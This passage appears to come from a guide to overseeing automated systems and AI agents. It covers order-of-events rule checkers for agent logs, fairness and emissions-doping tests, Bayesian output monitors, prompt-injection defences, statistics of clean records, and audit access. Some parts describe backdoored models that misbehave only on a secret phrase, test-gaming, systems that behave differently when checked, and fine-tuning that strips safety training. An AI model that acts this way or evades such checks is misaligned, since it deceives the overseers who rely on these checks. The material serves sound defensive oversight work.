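This check works only when the agent reports a match. If the agent reports that no combination of invoices matches the payment, there is nothing to add up, and the checker would have to repeat the whole search. An overseer should record such an answer as unchecked, not as passed. When the agent does report a match, the check tests only the total. With 40 invoices, several combinations may well add up to $1,515, and the sum doesn't show which of them the customer meant to pay.

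### Rules about the order of events

A run can violate a procedure even if every action in its log is acceptable by itself. For example, if an agent must check the refund policy before paying a refund, paying first is a violation, even though the log contains the same two actions as a correct run.

Xiao and colleagues give four rules of this kind:

- The agent may pay a refund only after it has checked the policy.
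- It may not change a customer's file once the money-laundering check is done.
- It may make at most two transfers.
- If it has read untrusted content, it must ask for confirmation again before it sends anything.

For each of the four rules, the test included a log that broke it using only actions that also occur in compliant logs. A checker that looks at one action at a time misses all four violations. The paper's checker caught all four and raised no alarm on the compliant logs.

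The checker reads the agent's tool calls in order, with their details and results. At each call, it checks whether simple statements are true, such as "this is a refund" or "there have been at most two transfers so far". The rules combine these statements using "always", "next", "until" and "eventually". The checker keeps track of what each rule still requires, so it never rereads earlier calls, and a log that is twice as long takes about twice as long to check.

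While a run is in progress, each contract has one of three verdicts. It is IDLE if the assumption has failed for good, FAIL if the agent has broken its guarantee for good, and ACTIVE in all other cases. Suppose that an agent looks up an order, pays a refund, closes the customer's ticket and stops. Assume that the environment did its part throughout. Three rules then give these verdicts:

| After this event | No refund before a policy check | Confirm each refund in the next action | Confirm each refund at some point |
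|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | ACTIVE | ACTIVE | ACTIVE |
| Pays the refund | FAIL | ACTIVE | ACTIVE |
| Closes the ticket | FAIL | FAIL | ACTIVE |
| Run ends | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL |

The agent breaks the first rule when it issues the refund, because a later policy check would not come before the refund. It breaks the second rule by closing the ticket, because that rule has a deadline of one action. In temporal logic, the third rule is G(refund → F confirmation), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". This rule has no deadline, so the agent can fail it only when the run ends.

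If an agent runs continuously, a duty to do something "eventually" never falls due. The people who write the norms can solve this by adding a deadline, such as 20 actions or the end of the working day.

A verdict of ACTIVE at the end of a run means that the agent broke no rule, but an agent that paid no refunds also gets this verdict, because it had nothing to confirm. An overseer who wants to know whether the agent sends its confirmations has to count the runs in which it was required to send one.

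Xiao and colleagues used their checker on 4,464 recorded runs from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The benchmark normally scores only whether the company's database ends up in the right state. By that measure, Claude 3.7 got 25% to 60% of the tasks right in all four of its attempts, depending on the domain. But it got no task right all four times without breaking a procedural rule.

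Most of that gap came from a single rule. The policies forbid an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 did so in 97–99% of its successful runs. Without this rule, it reliably completed 59%, 26% and 19% of the tasks in the three domains without violations. Some other violations look more serious. In 46% of its successful runs in the telecom domain, o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage. These models date from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents, but they illustrate how much checking only results can miss.

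A check on the order of events finds only violations that somebody has written a rule for. The checker found 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from another benchmark, SOPBench. The researchers then corrected the fact that mattered most to its verdicts, whether the agent's main action had succeeded. The share rose by only 0.3 percentage points, so the checker missed runs mostly because of gaps in the rules, not misread logs. False alarms were rare, with fewer than 1% of safe runs flagged for 19 of the 23 models tested. The 37 rules for τ²-bench also leave out every policy that depends on facts in the company's database, because a list of tool calls doesn't contain those facts.

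### Comparing similar cases

Some norms need at least two cases to check, such as the bank's equal-treatment norm for mortgages. The bank's norm had a sharp cutoff, applying to two incomes $100 apart but not $101 apart.

D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is your software on dope?*, proposed a more gradual condition, which later work calls func-cleanness. Let *P*(*x*) be the system's output for input *x*. Let *d* measure the distance between two inputs and *D* the distance between two outputs. The system is func-clean if

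*D*(*P*(*x*), *P*(*y*)) ≤ *f*(*d*(*x*, *y*))

for every standard input *x* and every other input *y*. The function *f* sets how far apart two outputs may be, given how far apart the inputs are.

Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) apply this condition to an imaginary university that uses software to score applicants for a PhD. The software considers the rank of an applicant's previous university, their grades and a standardised test. Suppose that each of these is a mark out of 100, and that Lena and Omar have the same marks except on the test, where Lena has 66 and Omar 60. One way to measure the distance between them is to average the squared differences and take the square root:

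*d* = √[(0² + 0² + 6²)/3] ≈ 3.5

For a similar scoring system, the researchers suggest an *f* with three steps. On a scale of 100 it looks like this:

| Distance between two applicants | Largest permitted gap between their scores |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 0.1 + 8 × distance |
| Over 1 and up to 10 | 0.1 + 4 × distance |
| Over 10 | 0.1 + 2 × distance |

Lena's and Omar's scores may therefore differ by up to 14 points. If Lena gets 74 and Omar gets 64, the gap is 10 points and the system complies with the norm. If Omar gets 55 instead, the gap is 19 points and the system has broken the norm.

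A single multiplier, though simpler, would be either too strict or too loose. Suppose the university requires a minimum level on the test, so that an applicant with a test mark of 50 gets 4 points more than one with 49. The distance between these two is only 0.58, so a single multiplier would have to be about 7 to allow the gap. But then Lena and Omar's scores could differ by 24 points, and their gap of 19 would pass. The stepped function allows the first two applicants to differ by up to 4.7 points and still flags the gap between Lena and Omar.

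The steps are also flawed because they can set a stricter limit for a less similar pair. Two applicants at a distance of 1 may have scores up to 8.1 points apart, but two at a distance of 1.1 may be only 4.5 points apart. The researchers offer this function only as an illustration, and in a real one the allowed gap should never shrink as the distance grows.

The condition also works better for scores than for decisions. If the university admits everyone with at least 60 points, it will accept an applicant with 60 and reject one with 59.9, even if the software scored both sensibly.

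If the university compared only real applicants with each other, it would discover Omar's low score only if somebody like Lena happened to apply. Biewer and colleagues therefore use a program that invents variations on Omar, runs the scoring system on each, and searches for the one that breaks the norm by the most. This requires permission to query the system but not access to its logic. The program reports the worst result as a number no greater than 1, where 0 means that the gap is exactly at the limit and a negative number means a violation. For Lena and Omar it would be (14 − 19)/14, or about −0.36.

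A violation shows that two scores are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. In the researchers' example, the program flags three of 4,096 applicants. One, Alexa, scores low enough to be rejected, but her invented counterpart, who differs only in having attended the university ranked one place lower, scores far higher. The employee reviewing her case finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, which suggests racial discrimination. Another flagged applicant, John, has a grade average of 1.8 and 13% on the test, and his counterpart scores far lower. The employee decides that John's score is the wrong one and rejects him.

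The check can't detect a system that treats everybody equally badly or gives the same score to people who deserve different ones. It also depends on the choice of *d*, just as the bank's equal-treatment norm depended on which customers counted as similar. The researchers called their monitor a toy example and had not yet tried it on a real admissions system.

### How one known test let diesel fraud pass

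Comparing similar cases can also expose a system that behaves well only under test conditions. To approve a new car, the European Union used to measure its emissions on a single speed profile, the New European Driving Cycle. A driver followed the profile for 1,180 seconds while the car stood on rollers in a laboratory. The speeds and conditions were public, and manufacturers wrote software that recognised the test and reduced the cleaning of the exhaust at other times. The official measurements were accurate but covered only one input, and manufacturers sold millions of cars with this software over more than ten years.

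D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate the trick with a small program that reads the throttle position, from 0 to 2. The official test uses only positions up to 1. The honest version always emits half the throttle value in nitrogen oxides (NOx). The dishonest version does the same up to 1, but above that it emits half the square of the throttle value. At full throttle, the honest version emits 1 unit and the dishonest one emits 2. An inspector who tries only the positions in the official test will find no difference between them.

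The remedy is to test close to the official cycle as well as on it. Under this norm, if the driver stays within a set margin of the official speeds, the emissions must stay within a set margin of the official result. The norm doesn't limit emissions when the speeds are further off. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) sets these margins at 15 km/h and 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, and reports tests of a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a Renault diesel engine. On the official cycle, the car emitted 180 mg/km. With stronger acceleration in some phases, it emitted 204 mg/km, which complies. In a third test, the target speed rose and fell in waves of up to 5 km/h around the official profile, and the car emitted 584 mg/km, which broke the norm.

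In *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space*, Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment on the same model of car. They drove each cycle twice, and emissions on the official cycle averaged 182 mg/km. In one new test, the driver drove the official cycle twice without a break, and the table gives the emissions for the second half.

| Test drive | Largest departure from the official speed | NOx (mg/km) | Above the official cycle | Verdict |
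|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in waves, first drive | 18 km/h | 483 | 301 | Pass |
| Speed in waves, second drive | 13 km/h | 632 | 450 | Fail |
| Cycle driven twice, first drive | Under 15 km/h | 382 | 200 | Fail |
| Cycle driven twice, second drive | 25 km/h | 408 | 226 | Pass |

Both passes are misleading. The car emitted far more than the norm allows, but the driver had deviated from the official speed by more than 15 km/h, so the contract's assumption had failed and the norm no longer applied. Recording these drives as "not applicable" would be more accurate than counting them as passes, which would lead a tester to report that the car met the norm half the time.

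Bad timing can easily cause such departures. If a driver starts braking five seconds late, and the car slows by 1 metre per second every second, it will be 18 km/h too fast for a while even though the driver makes every manoeuvre in the profile. Biewer and colleagues therefore also define a comparison that matches each moment with the most similar one within a few seconds.

The verdict can depend on how the tester matches the moments. In another test, the researchers changed the order of the phases within the official cycle, and the car emitted 392 mg/km on the first drive. The car failed when the official speeds could be matched in any order, which put the drive within 3 km/h of them, but it passed when they had to be matched in the planned order, which put the driver 16 km/h off at one point. Testers should therefore choose the method of comparison before they see the emissions.

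The researchers count the failed drives as evidence of doping, their term for hidden functions that work against the interests of users or society. The car was certified at 60.8 mg/km but emitted three times as much even on the official cycle. The 2019 paper attributes a similar mismatch to a probable lack of calibration and of the fine-tuning that manufacturers do before official tests. Emission systems also clean themselves occasionally, which looks random from outside and can affect a single drive. The tests show that small changes in driving can multiply this car's emissions, but they don't show that anyone intended this. D'Argenio and colleagues consider intent very difficult to determine and leave it out of their definitions.

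There are too many speed profiles near the official cycle to drive them all, so Biewer and colleagues' 2023 article uses a computer search to find ones worth testing. The researchers recorded ordinary trips in two Audi A6 cars and used the data to predict emissions at each speed and acceleration. A program then searched for the profile with the highest predicted emissions that stayed within 15 km/h of the official cycle. For the 2020 car, it found a profile with predicted emissions of 182 mg/km, compared with a predicted 86 mg/km on the official cycle. For the 2021 car, the highest prediction it found was 11 mg/km, compared with 9 mg/km on the official cycle. The researchers left driving these profiles in a real car to later work.

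The authorities have since replaced the old cycle with a more realistic one and added tests on public roads. The new laboratory test is still a single profile, so the road tests probably do more to prevent the same fraud.

### Judging an output in its context

A hospital may want to know whether a diagnosis is acceptable for a particular patient, even if no similar patient is available for comparison. In *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks*, Onnes, Dastani and Renooij compare an AI system's answers with a separate model of what is acceptable. Their model is a Bayesian network, a diagram that links variables whose values depend on each other and stores their probabilities. Experts can build the network by hand and read it, even if the AI system it monitors is a black box. The network also contains facts about the context that the AI system doesn't use.

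The monitor takes the system's input *i*, its output *o* and the context. It then calculates

conflict = log [*P*(*o*) × *P*(*i*) / *P*(*o* and *i*)] = log [*P*(*o*) / *P*(*o* given *i*)]

with probabilities that the network supplies for that context. The conflict is above 0 if the input makes the output less likely than it was before. An obvious rule is therefore to flag every case above 0, and the researchers originally did so.

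Suppose that there are four possible diagnoses. The table shows how this rule treats two answers, next to the rule that replaced it:

| Probability before the input | Probability given the input | Fixed threshold of 0 | Context-dependent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | Flag | No flag |
| 5% | 15% | No flag | Flag |

The fixed threshold gets both cases wrong. The first diagnosis has become slightly less likely but is still the best answer. The second has become three times as likely, but at 15% it can't be the best of the four, because the other three share the remaining 85%. The check should test whether the output is plausible given the input, not whether the input made it more or less plausible.

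The new threshold is log (*r* × *P*(*o*)), where *r* is the number of possible outputs. It depends on the context because *P*(*o*) does. *P*(*o*) cancels out when the conflict is compared with this threshold, so the rule flags an output if its probability given the input and the context is below 1/*r*. The AI system is supposed to choose the most likely of *r* answers, which always has a probability of at least 1/*r*. If the network gives the system's output a lower probability than that, another answer must be more likely according to the network.

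The rule sets a low threshold for an answer to pass. With four diagnoses, an answer with a probability of 30% isn't flagged even if another has 65%. The threshold also falls as the list of possible answers grows. With 20 diagnoses, the system's answer passes if its probability is at least 5%, so a hospital could weaken the check just by adding rare diseases to the list.

Onnes and colleagues tested the thresholds on CHILD, a network that medical experts at the Great Ormond Street children's hospital in London helped to build. CHILD supports a first diagnosis of heart disease in newborn babies from information given over the phone. To simulate the AI system, they used the same probabilities but kept only the disease and four reported findings, such as an X-ray report. The monitor also knew the baby's age and whether the baby had lacked oxygen at birth. Combining 40 sets of findings with six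 contexts gave 240 cases.

An older conflict measure, which also reacts to contradictions among the findings themselves, flagged 28 cases. The new measure flagged 12 with the fixed threshold and five with the context-dependent one. The three methods had only one flagged case in common. For one set of findings, the simulated system diagnosed Fallot, a heart defect. The older measure flagged this diagnosis in all six contexts, while the new measure with the fixed threshold never flagged it. With the context-dependent threshold, the new measure flagged it only for the youngest babies who had lacked oxygen at birth.

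The experiment shows that the choice of threshold matters, but not which threshold is best, because nobody knew which of the 240 diagnoses were unacceptable. Five flags could mean few false alarms or many missed errors. To find out which, the researchers would need a children's heart specialist to judge the cases. They also made the two models match on everything except the context. With a real AI system, the monitor would also flag cases where the two models differed on the medicine itself, and an overseer couldn't easily tell which model was wrong.

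### Automated or manual checks

A person compares the drone's flight with its norms by hand, which is manageable for one flight and three boundaries. A refund agent may take thousands of actions in a night. At 10 seconds per action, a person would need almost three hours to check a log of 1,000 actions.

Automated checks differ greatly in speed too. Xiao and colleagues compare several defences for an agent whose tools return text with hidden instructions from an attacker. They tested their own rules, which track where each piece of data came from, on recorded runs, and took the other figures from published results:

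| Defence | Time per tool call | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | 72.6% |
| Rules about where data came from | 0.16 ms | 11.1% | 71.8% |
| Trained classifier | About 50 ms | 8.0% | 41.9% |
| Language model that filters the tools | About 500 ms | 6.8% | 71.8% |

The slower methods let fewer attacks through, but the gain is small for the time they take. The classifier also stops a lot of harmless work. A second set of rules let only 0.8% of the attacks through, but the researchers derived it from those same attacks, so it might do worse on new ones.

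These defences can run while an agent is waiting, but a delay of half a second per call is then a nuisance. Speed matters less after a run. At these speeds, the rules can check a log of 1,000 calls in less than a second and the language model can do it in a little over eight minutes, so a shop that reviews its agent's log in the morning has plenty of time to run both.

Spending more time on a check doesn't always produce a better verdict. R-Judge is a collection of 571 records of agents' behaviour, 301 of them unsafe. On a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, the rules of Xiao and colleagues reached 92%, people about 89% and the language model GPT-4o 74%. A slower system that looks up earlier cases and passes them to a language model did better than the rules. Of the runs the rules flagged, 97% were unsafe, but the rules missed 13% of the unsafe runs. Whether those missed runs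 were unsafe depended on the meaning of the text, not on which tools the agent had used. For example, a list of tool calls doesn't reveal that an agent gave a customer misleading advice.

Rules always give the same verdict on the same log, whereas a language model may not. If an operator disputes a finding, anyone can repeat the check. However, a mistake in a rule affects every run. Xiao and colleagues have a language model turn written policies into formal rules, then translate each rule back into plain language so that a person can review it. Reviewing these translations for an hour may prevent more errors than reading logs for an hour.

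It makes sense to run the rules on every log and reserve human review for flagged cases and for norms that depend on meaning. People should also read some of the logs that passed, since otherwise nobody would discover a missing rule.

When a check searches for a violation, the time limit affects how much confidence to place in a search that finds nothing. If the fairness monitor finds a variation on Omar that breaks the norm, the violation is certain however long the search took. If it finds none, an hour-long search is stronger evidence of compliance than a one-second search.

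Physical tests allow much less searching. A car must cool down for 6 to 36 hours before each official emissions test, so a laboratory can test one car only about once a day and has to choose its speed profiles carefully. For the refund agent, the deadline for review is the start of its next run. If it starts work again at 6 p.m., a review that finishes at 5 can still change the conditions for that night, but during a week-long review the agent may repeat the same mistake every night.

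## How much a clean record proves

Suppose the refund agent has completed 300 runs and the output checks found no deviation in any of them. This record shows that deviations are probably rarer than a certain rate, but not that the agent never breaks the norms. The rate depends on the number of runs and on what share of deviations the checks would have caught.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that a run contains a deviation. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record of 300 runs lets the overseer dismiss a deviation rate of 5%, because at that rate such a record would occur about twice in ten million tries. It doesn't rule out a rate of 0.1%, at which 300 clean runs would occur 74% of the time.

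By convention, statisticians keep every rate at which such a record would occur at least 5% of the time. The highest of these rates is the 95% upper bound, which solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the deviation rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 clean runs. At that rate, an agent that runs 10,000 times a year would deviate about 100 times a year.

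Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to warn surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations without complications. No patient in the published series he examined lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper bound on that risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12% per operation, depending on the series.

The bound is a poor estimate of the actual rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. A shop that budgets for deviations in 1% of runs may hire reviewers with money it needs elsewhere. If the manager treats all rates as equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after 300 clean runs is about 0.33%. Another common starting assumption gives 0.17%. Winkler and colleagues recommend starting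 from what people already know about the system instead.

For rare harms, the number of runs needed is enormous. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove they are safe. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same figure. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

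Waymo has since driven almost that far, but its cars carried passengers and had some crashes. The company therefore compares its crash rates with those of human drivers instead of relying on a clean record. In June, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars, over more than 220 million miles, had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. By September, Waymo put its total at 270 million miles.

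Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test result should change someone's mind. Suppose an overseer thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers at a certain rate or at half that rate. The model then passes 520 tests, the number of requests in a widely used set of harmful requests.

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Chance of the higher rate after 520 clean tests |
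|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 49% |

The clean record is strong evidence in the first row and almost no evidence in the last. In the middle row, one harmful answer would have raised the chance from 50% to 61%, which is more than 520 clean answers lowered it.

Better tests help more than extra ones. Suppose a skilled tester could provoke harm from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If that tester tries once and fails, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. Kaur calculates that, in the middle row's case, ordinary tests would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence.

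All of these calculations require the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how AI developers report results of zero, and points out that 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule doesn't establish that nothing happened. Four failures in 1,000 runs would also round to 0%. Even when the number of runs is stated, the runs may not be independent. One developer's result came from repeated attempts at a single task.

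Before seeing the results, the overseer should also decide when to start counting. An agent that deviates in 1% of its runs has about an 80% chance of producing 300 clean runs in a row at some point in 3,000 runs. A company that reports only that stretch can make the agent look more reliable than it is.

### What checks and samples miss

A run counts as clean when the check finds nothing, which may only mean that the check missed something. If the check catches a share *s* of deviations, the bound becomes

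*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *s*)

300 clean runs are consistent with a deviation rate as high as 1% if the check catches every deviation, 2% if it catches half, and 10% if it catches a tenth. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises medical researchers to ask, when a trial reports no side effects, how thoroughly anybody looked for them, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* estimated that individual medical reviewers caught between 6% and 93% of adverse events.

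The formula assumes that the check is equally likely to catch every deviation. The check cannot catch a deviation that no rule covers, so no number of clean runs gives an upper bound on how often such deviations happen.

When people have to read the logs, they often read only a sample. Suppose five runs contain deviations and an overseer reads a random 10% of all runs. Each of the five has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

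| Runs with deviations | Chance that a 10% sample contains none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 29 | 5% |

The overseer would have to read the logs of about 45% of the runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the five deviating runs. If the overseer reads only 10% and overlooks half of the deviations in those logs, they will miss all five 77% of the time.

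A small sample works well for detecting a common fault but poorly for finding a handful of deviations. The sample has to be random, because an overseer who always reads the first tenth of the night's log will never find a fault that appears only later in the night.

### Few deviations, many alarms

A program can check every run, but it will also flag some that are fine. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs contain a deviation, and that the program catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

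| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a deviation | 9 | 1 |
| Clean runs | 200 | 9,790 |

Only about 4% of the flags mark real deviations. If each flag takes five minutes to investigate, staff will spend more than 17 hours confirming nine deviations.

The proportion of flags that are real depends on both the quality of the check and how common deviations are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 runs contained deviations, the same program would produce 900 true flags and 180 false ones. A check that works well when an agent deviates often can therefore seem much worse once the agent improves. With only 10 deviations, the program would have to cut its false-flag rate from 2% to 0.1% for about half of its flags to be real.

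False alarms can be hard to count when a monitor acts on them. If a car's monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how analysts can use data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, although the result depends on their model of the traffic. The paper also finds that failure logs that don't separate missed dangers from false alarms can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to use the logs cautiously.

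### Looking beyond the flags

The program's one missed deviation is somewhere among 9,791 unflagged runs. A recent simulation offers some evidence on whether checking unflagged runs is worthwhile, although it concerns food benefits rather than AI supervision.

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, studied the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits themselves if the money they overpay or underpay reaches 6% of the total. In the simulation's data, 26 states and the District of Columbia were at or above that threshold. Chohlas-Wood compared three ways of choosing what staff should double-check before a payment goes out:

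| What staff review | Jurisdictions brought below 6% (of 27) |
|---|---|
| Only discrepancies that an AI tool has flagged | 19 |
| Cases that a statistical model ranks as most likely to contain errors | 25 |
| Flagged discrepancies first, then unflagged cases in order of risk | 26 |

Checking flags alone was not enough because the simulated tool could detect only errors visible in the case file. If an applicant never mentions a second job, no document contradicts the application. In Massachusetts, staff ran out of flags to check while the error rate was still above 6%. Flags did reduce the work, since reviewing by risk alone typically took about seven times as much work as the combined method.

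Even with the combined method, the District of Columbia removed 55% of the misspent money, short of its target of about 57%, partly because staff who had checked a flag didn't search the rest of that case. An overseer of AI agents could make the same mistake by treating the flagged action as the only thing wrong with a run.

These flags were simulated. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the tool would flag 80% of the errors it could detect and that 80% of its flags would be right. Depending on which errors the tool could detect, the result for flags alone ranged from 14 jurisdictions to all 27, while the combined method stayed between 25 and 27. Reviewing unflagged cases therefore mainly protected against errors the tool couldn't detect. Less accurate flags would reduce the savings. If only 4% were right, as in the earlier example, staff would have to check nearly 20 times as many flags to find each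 real error.

Reading unflagged logs won't reveal a deviation that leaves no trace in them. SNAP's auditors address this by re-interviewing a random sample of households each month and collecting new information. The shop could similarly phone a few randomly chosen customers to ask what they returned and how much they got back.

### When past runs stop counting

The rule of three requires independent runs, stable conditions and an unchanged system. Salako and Muhammad describe independence as "only approximate, at best" for software whose successive decisions affect each other.

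Runs that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. If the 300 refund runs came from 30 faulty products, with ten nearly identical claims for each, they are closer to 30 observations than to 300, so the upper bound is about 10%.

A shared cause can also make a chain of failures much more likely. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with two steps. Suppose a hidden condition is present in 1% of sessions, and the agent succeeds at both steps when the condition is present and at neither when it is absent. Testers who try each step in separate sessions find a 1% success rate for each. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.01% chance of completing the task, but the real chance is 1%, a hundred times higher.

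How much a clean record proves also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a four-step task with a record of ten failed attempts at each step. They ask how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. An agent that saves its work between runs therefore needs a much longer clean record to justify the same number of attempts.

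A clean record can count for less when conditions change, even if the system stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, ask how much a clean winter of self-driving should count towards a claim about summer. In their example, 14% of winter situations are hazardous but only 9% of summer ones, so an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. They calculate that 1,000 clean situations in winter count as about 120 in summer. More winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. The method also depends on the new conditions being no worse, so a clean summer wouldn't count as much towards a claim about winter.

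A software update can quickly end a clean record. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, about a fault in 3,067 vehicles. The cars stopped for school buses but sometimes drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo had long programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses without causing this fault, which appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The first known case followed on 22 September, and police issued 12 citations before the fix reached every car in November. No collisions resulted. The NTSB, the US transport safety board, has since investigated further school-bus incidents in Austin from January 2026.

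No matter how many buses the cars had passed correctly before August, that record couldn't rule out a fault that didn't yet exist. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore accepts tests as evidence of reliability only if they used the same version of the software. By that standard, nobody should treat Waymo's 270 million miles as the record of a single version.

Starting again from zero after every update would take a lot of work, and old logs can still help answer some questions. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) replay them in *AGENT-RISK* to predict the effect of a change. Suppose the shop adds a gate, a program that scores each action and blocks risky ones. If the gate would have blocked nothing in an old run, that run's result still holds. If the gate would have ended the run, the log shows what harm had already happened, provided it records when the harm occurred.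 In their experiments, leaving out the timing raised the upper limit on harm by up to 2.5 times.

When a gate refuses an action and lets the agent try something else, old logs can't show what the agent would try. Zhao and colleagues couldn't decide from 7,200 logged runs whether either of two such gates was acceptable. They then restored saved copies of the agent's working environment and reran only the runs that each gate would have blocked. This led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent. The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't anticipate the gate.

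More generally, if a system behaves differently when somebody checks it, as the diesel cars did, its checked runs reveal little about the others.

### Whether auditors need to look inside

Counting clean runs helps an overseer estimate how often a system fails on its usual inputs. Auditors often want to know what the system might do with an unusual input, and researchers disagree about how much auditors can learn about that without looking inside the system.

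Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a modern AI system accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to test more than a tiny fraction of them. For example, ordinary tests would almost never reveal a planted backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when it reads a secret phrase. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. When testers do find a failure, its cause may remain unclear because they can't separate the model from the filters around it.

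With access to a model's internals, auditors can calculate which changes to an input would most likely make it fail, instead of guessing. They can also train the model a little further (fine-tuning) to see whether a dangerous ability returns. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Auditors could not foresee this from the original model's clean record.

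A model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. Conversations can produce examples of flattery but can't rule it out. If the auditor could show that the model's internal activity doesn't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, it would be much harder to believe that the model adjusts its answers to their politics. But the auditor may find no difference only because the tool was too weak to detect one, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are imperfect.

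They also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. A shop could ask its supplier for some of this without needing anybody who can analyse a neural network.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for testing systems from the outside. Auditors can easily repeat their queries, and the results come from the system itself rather than from a description of it. Outside testing also avoids some of the risks of deeper access. But the paper describes outside access as the necessary minimum and discusses when auditors need more, so it doesn't really contradict Casper and colleagues.

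Access can also fall between these extremes. Zhao and colleagues used reruns to answer questions that they could not answer from the logs. The reruns required saved copies of the agent's environment, but not access to the model's internals.

How much access an auditor needs depends partly on how rare the harm is. Ordinary checks can easily detect a refund error that occurs in one run out of 200, but not a catastrophic failure that occurs in one run out of a million. Kaur considers a budget of 100,000 independent tests. For any harm rate below about 14 in a million, even a perfect result can't double the odds that the true rate is half that figure rather than the figure itself. Kaur concludes that for such harms, people should stop asking for larger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

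Casper and colleagues suggest ways to let auditors examine a model's internals without leaking the model. Auditors could run their analyses through a restricted interface or work at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors work on site. A regulator might be able to require such access, but a business that rents its model usually can't.

The shop still has good reason to check from outside, because an audit of the model wouldn't cover the shop's own refund limits, tools and customers. Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can create false trust, so the shop should state exactly what it tested. It might report that it found no deviations in 300 runs of the current version, but that its check catches only about half of deviations, so the rate could be as high as 2%. If that rate is too high, the shop needs more evidence or tighter limits on what the agent can do.

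## Revising norms from recorded deviations

After an output check finds a deviation, someone has to decide what to change before the next run. They can't tell from an entry such as "crossed the restricted zone" in the drone's debrief report whether to repair the drone, add a line to the pre-flight checklist, rewrite the rule about the zone, or correct the map that the evaluator used.

### Finding the cause

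| Cause | What the records tend to show | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty system | The inputs were sound, but the system broke the norm | Repair or replace the system, or give it an easier task |
| Missing input criterion | Every written criterion held, but the failed runs share a condition that nobody checks | Add a criterion |
| Bad norm | The people affected don't object to what the system did, or obeying the norm caused harm | Rewrite the norm |
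| Operator's error | A criterion existed, but the operator skipped or misread it | Train the operator, or block the launch until the operator completes the check |
| Faulty check | A second source contradicts the verdict | Correct the check and repeat it on old logs |

The overseer should rule out a faulty check first, because every other diagnosis relies on the check. If the check was faulty, earlier runs that passed may also contain deviations.

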